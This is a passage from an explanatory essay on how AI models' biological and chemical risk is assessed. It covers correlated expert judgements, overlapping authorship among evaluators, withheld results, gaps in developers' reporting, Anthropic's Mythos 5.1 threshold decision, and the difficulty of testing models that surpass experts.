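The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the correlation between biological assessors' errors is unknown. The Active Site forecasts are weak evidence that it isn't zero, because the typical virologist, biosecurity expert and superforecaster all overestimated the beginners. Assessors could measure the correlation by giving a panel questions that an experiment will later settle and comparing the members' mistakes.

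Assessors can also keep judgements more independent by collecting each expert's rating before the panel discusses the model. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028, then asked again after showing them the trial results and one another's forecasts. The second answers were much closer together. Some of this agreement came from good new evidence, but some may have come from forecasters moving towards the group, and nobody can separate the two effects afterwards.

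Correlated opinions do less harm in cybersecurity than in biology. If five hackers from the same company all think a network is secure, a model that breaks into it proves them wrong. In biology the problem is also harder to fix, because rules on clearances and restricted information prevent many experts with different backgrounds from seeing the evidence.

### The same people in several roles

The biological evidence also comes from few people. SecureBio helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, ran it on GPT-5.5 and interpreted the score. Four people who helped write the test also helped write the study by Zhang and colleagues. Luca Righetti was a senior author of Active Site's trial, wrote METR's account of it, and helped write Reed and colleagues' review of how developers report their tests. Nelly Mak helped write both the essay against the tacit-knowledge barrier and the reanalysis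 that found tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier.

Critics of biological tests belong to the same circle as the people who produce them. In its article on the tests' weaknesses, Epoch AI thanks Righetti and four people who co-wrote the Virology Capabilities Test for their feedback. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped pay for the test and the trial. It also had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

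None of this is evidence of dishonesty. Active Site published a result that disappointed most forecasters and didn't simply rule out risk, even though an industry body paid for part of the work. A critic of virology tests also has good reason to consult the people who write them. But when five publications agree, a reader may be counting the same few opinions several times.

The reanalysis shows that a small field can still correct itself. A second team used Active Site's records to discover that the original coding of one task had hidden many of the failures. Researchers with no ties to any of these organisations could do the same if they had access to such records.

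### What outsiders cannot see

Much of the biological evidence is secret, so readers have to trust whoever decides what to publish. Under SecureBio's written rules, SecureBio controls what its public reports conclude. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed for making their model look bad.

SecureBio withholds information hazards. It identifies them with a list of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, or by consulting people from universities, governments and civil society. If it removes something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. This is better than an unexplained gap, but readers can't check whether what it tells them is right, and SecureBio wrote the list of prompts itself.

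SecureBio runs its private tests for developers without giving them the solutions and reports only overall scores, so a company can't train its model to pass particular questions. It also withholds some questions from everyone outside the organisation. If a model did much better on the shared questions than on the withheld ones, SecureBio would suspect that the model had seen the shared ones in training.

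Developers leave much more out of their reports than safety requires. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, including the number of questions, who graded the answers and how often the graders agreed. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria in the comparison were not met, even partially, by any of the three reports.

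The missing information included example questions and a full account of how the testers tried to bring out each model's ability. No report clearly specified what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without that, a company can find a reason to dismiss any alarming result after seeing it. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed, and letting an independent organisation check the rest privately and vouch for it.

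The comparison covered only benchmarks, not red teaming or uplift trials, and all three reports date from spring 2025. Anthropic's later report on Mythos Preview is better in some respects, because it gives the size of each group in the virology trial and the score that would have counted as notable on each test. But the model passed the notable score on the Virology Capabilities Test and missed it on the written procedure, so Anthropic still had to judge which result mattered more.

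Epoch AI found that Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores in its trial of Claude Opus 4, although that information would have been very unlikely to help a terrorist. Anthropic had written that a fivefold improvement in the trial would indicate significant additional risk, and that people with only the internet scored 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, so either scores could go above 100% or no model could have reached the threshold.

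Epoch AI concluded that readers had little choice but to take the companies' word for many of their results. It still thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Opus 4, because the evidence couldn't rule out serious risk. Poor evidence can justify caution, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding that a model is safe to release.

### The decision on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic made that second kind of decision when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained below its upper biological threshold. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed it, but they were much less comfortable with how much the conclusion depended on a few people's judgement. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three judged how far the model could help with chemical weapons. If those three people's errors correlated at 0.5, their judgements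 would carry as much information as those of 1.5 independent judges.

The reviewers also questioned one of the objective tests, which Anthropic had already used on Mythos Preview. In this test, from the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, people or models analyse a small set of laboratory measurements and then design genetic sequences that work better. Dyno had scores from 57 skilled people, far more than most biological tests have, and the data were unpublished, so no model could have memorised the answers. Mythos Preview did better on average than three-quarters of those people but didn't match the best.

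People had two to three hours for this test. The models could use their tools for up to two hours and had an allowance of one million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which would cost about $50 at the price of a closely related model. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1, so a larger allowance might have raised the model's score. Anthropic could check this cheaply and without hiring biologists.

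The reviewers' main recommendation was that outside experts examine the evidence Anthropic hadn't published. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to study other risks, such as its ability to act without supervision, but it disclosed no similar outside check on chemical and biological risks. Until it discloses one, the reviewers' agreement adds only a little confidence, because they relied on Anthropic's account of its own tests and would have missed any important weakness that account left out.

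### When models know more than the experts

More biologists would help with most of these problems, but models are starting to become too capable to test against experts. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, which Donoughe wrote as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, argues that such testing stops working once models are better than the scientists who supply the answers.

SecureBio has responded partly by writing harder questions. A successor to the Virology Capabilities Test is due soon. Experts score below 15% on SecureBio's World Class Biology test, which often requires unpublished insights, while GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Very few people can write such questions, and perhaps even fewer can check them.

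Mistakes in the official answers also matter more as models improve. If 10% of them were wrong, a model that was always right would score about 90%, and a weaker model that shared the experts' mistakes could beat it. Donoughe reports that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another, even on subjects they think are uncontroversial, so such errors may be fairly common.

He proposes asking models to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done, and then doing the experiment. No expert has to know the answer in advance, and the result settles any dispute. Dyno's test similarly compares the model's predictions with measurements. SecureBio has also had a laboratory robot follow a procedure written by a model, then confirmed that the robot had correctly assembled a piece of DNA. Tests like these would give biology something closer to the captured flag in a hacking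 exercise.

Donoughe acknowledges that the method doesn't suit new ideas, theories or judgements about which research to pursue, since their value may not become clear for years. Anthropic's experts rated Mythos Preview poorly on this kind of judgement, and their opinion was a large part of the case that the model remained below the upper threshold. Assessors also can't test the most dangerous predictions in a laboratory. If a model proposed a way to make a pathogen spread more easily, the only conclusive test would be to make the pathogen.
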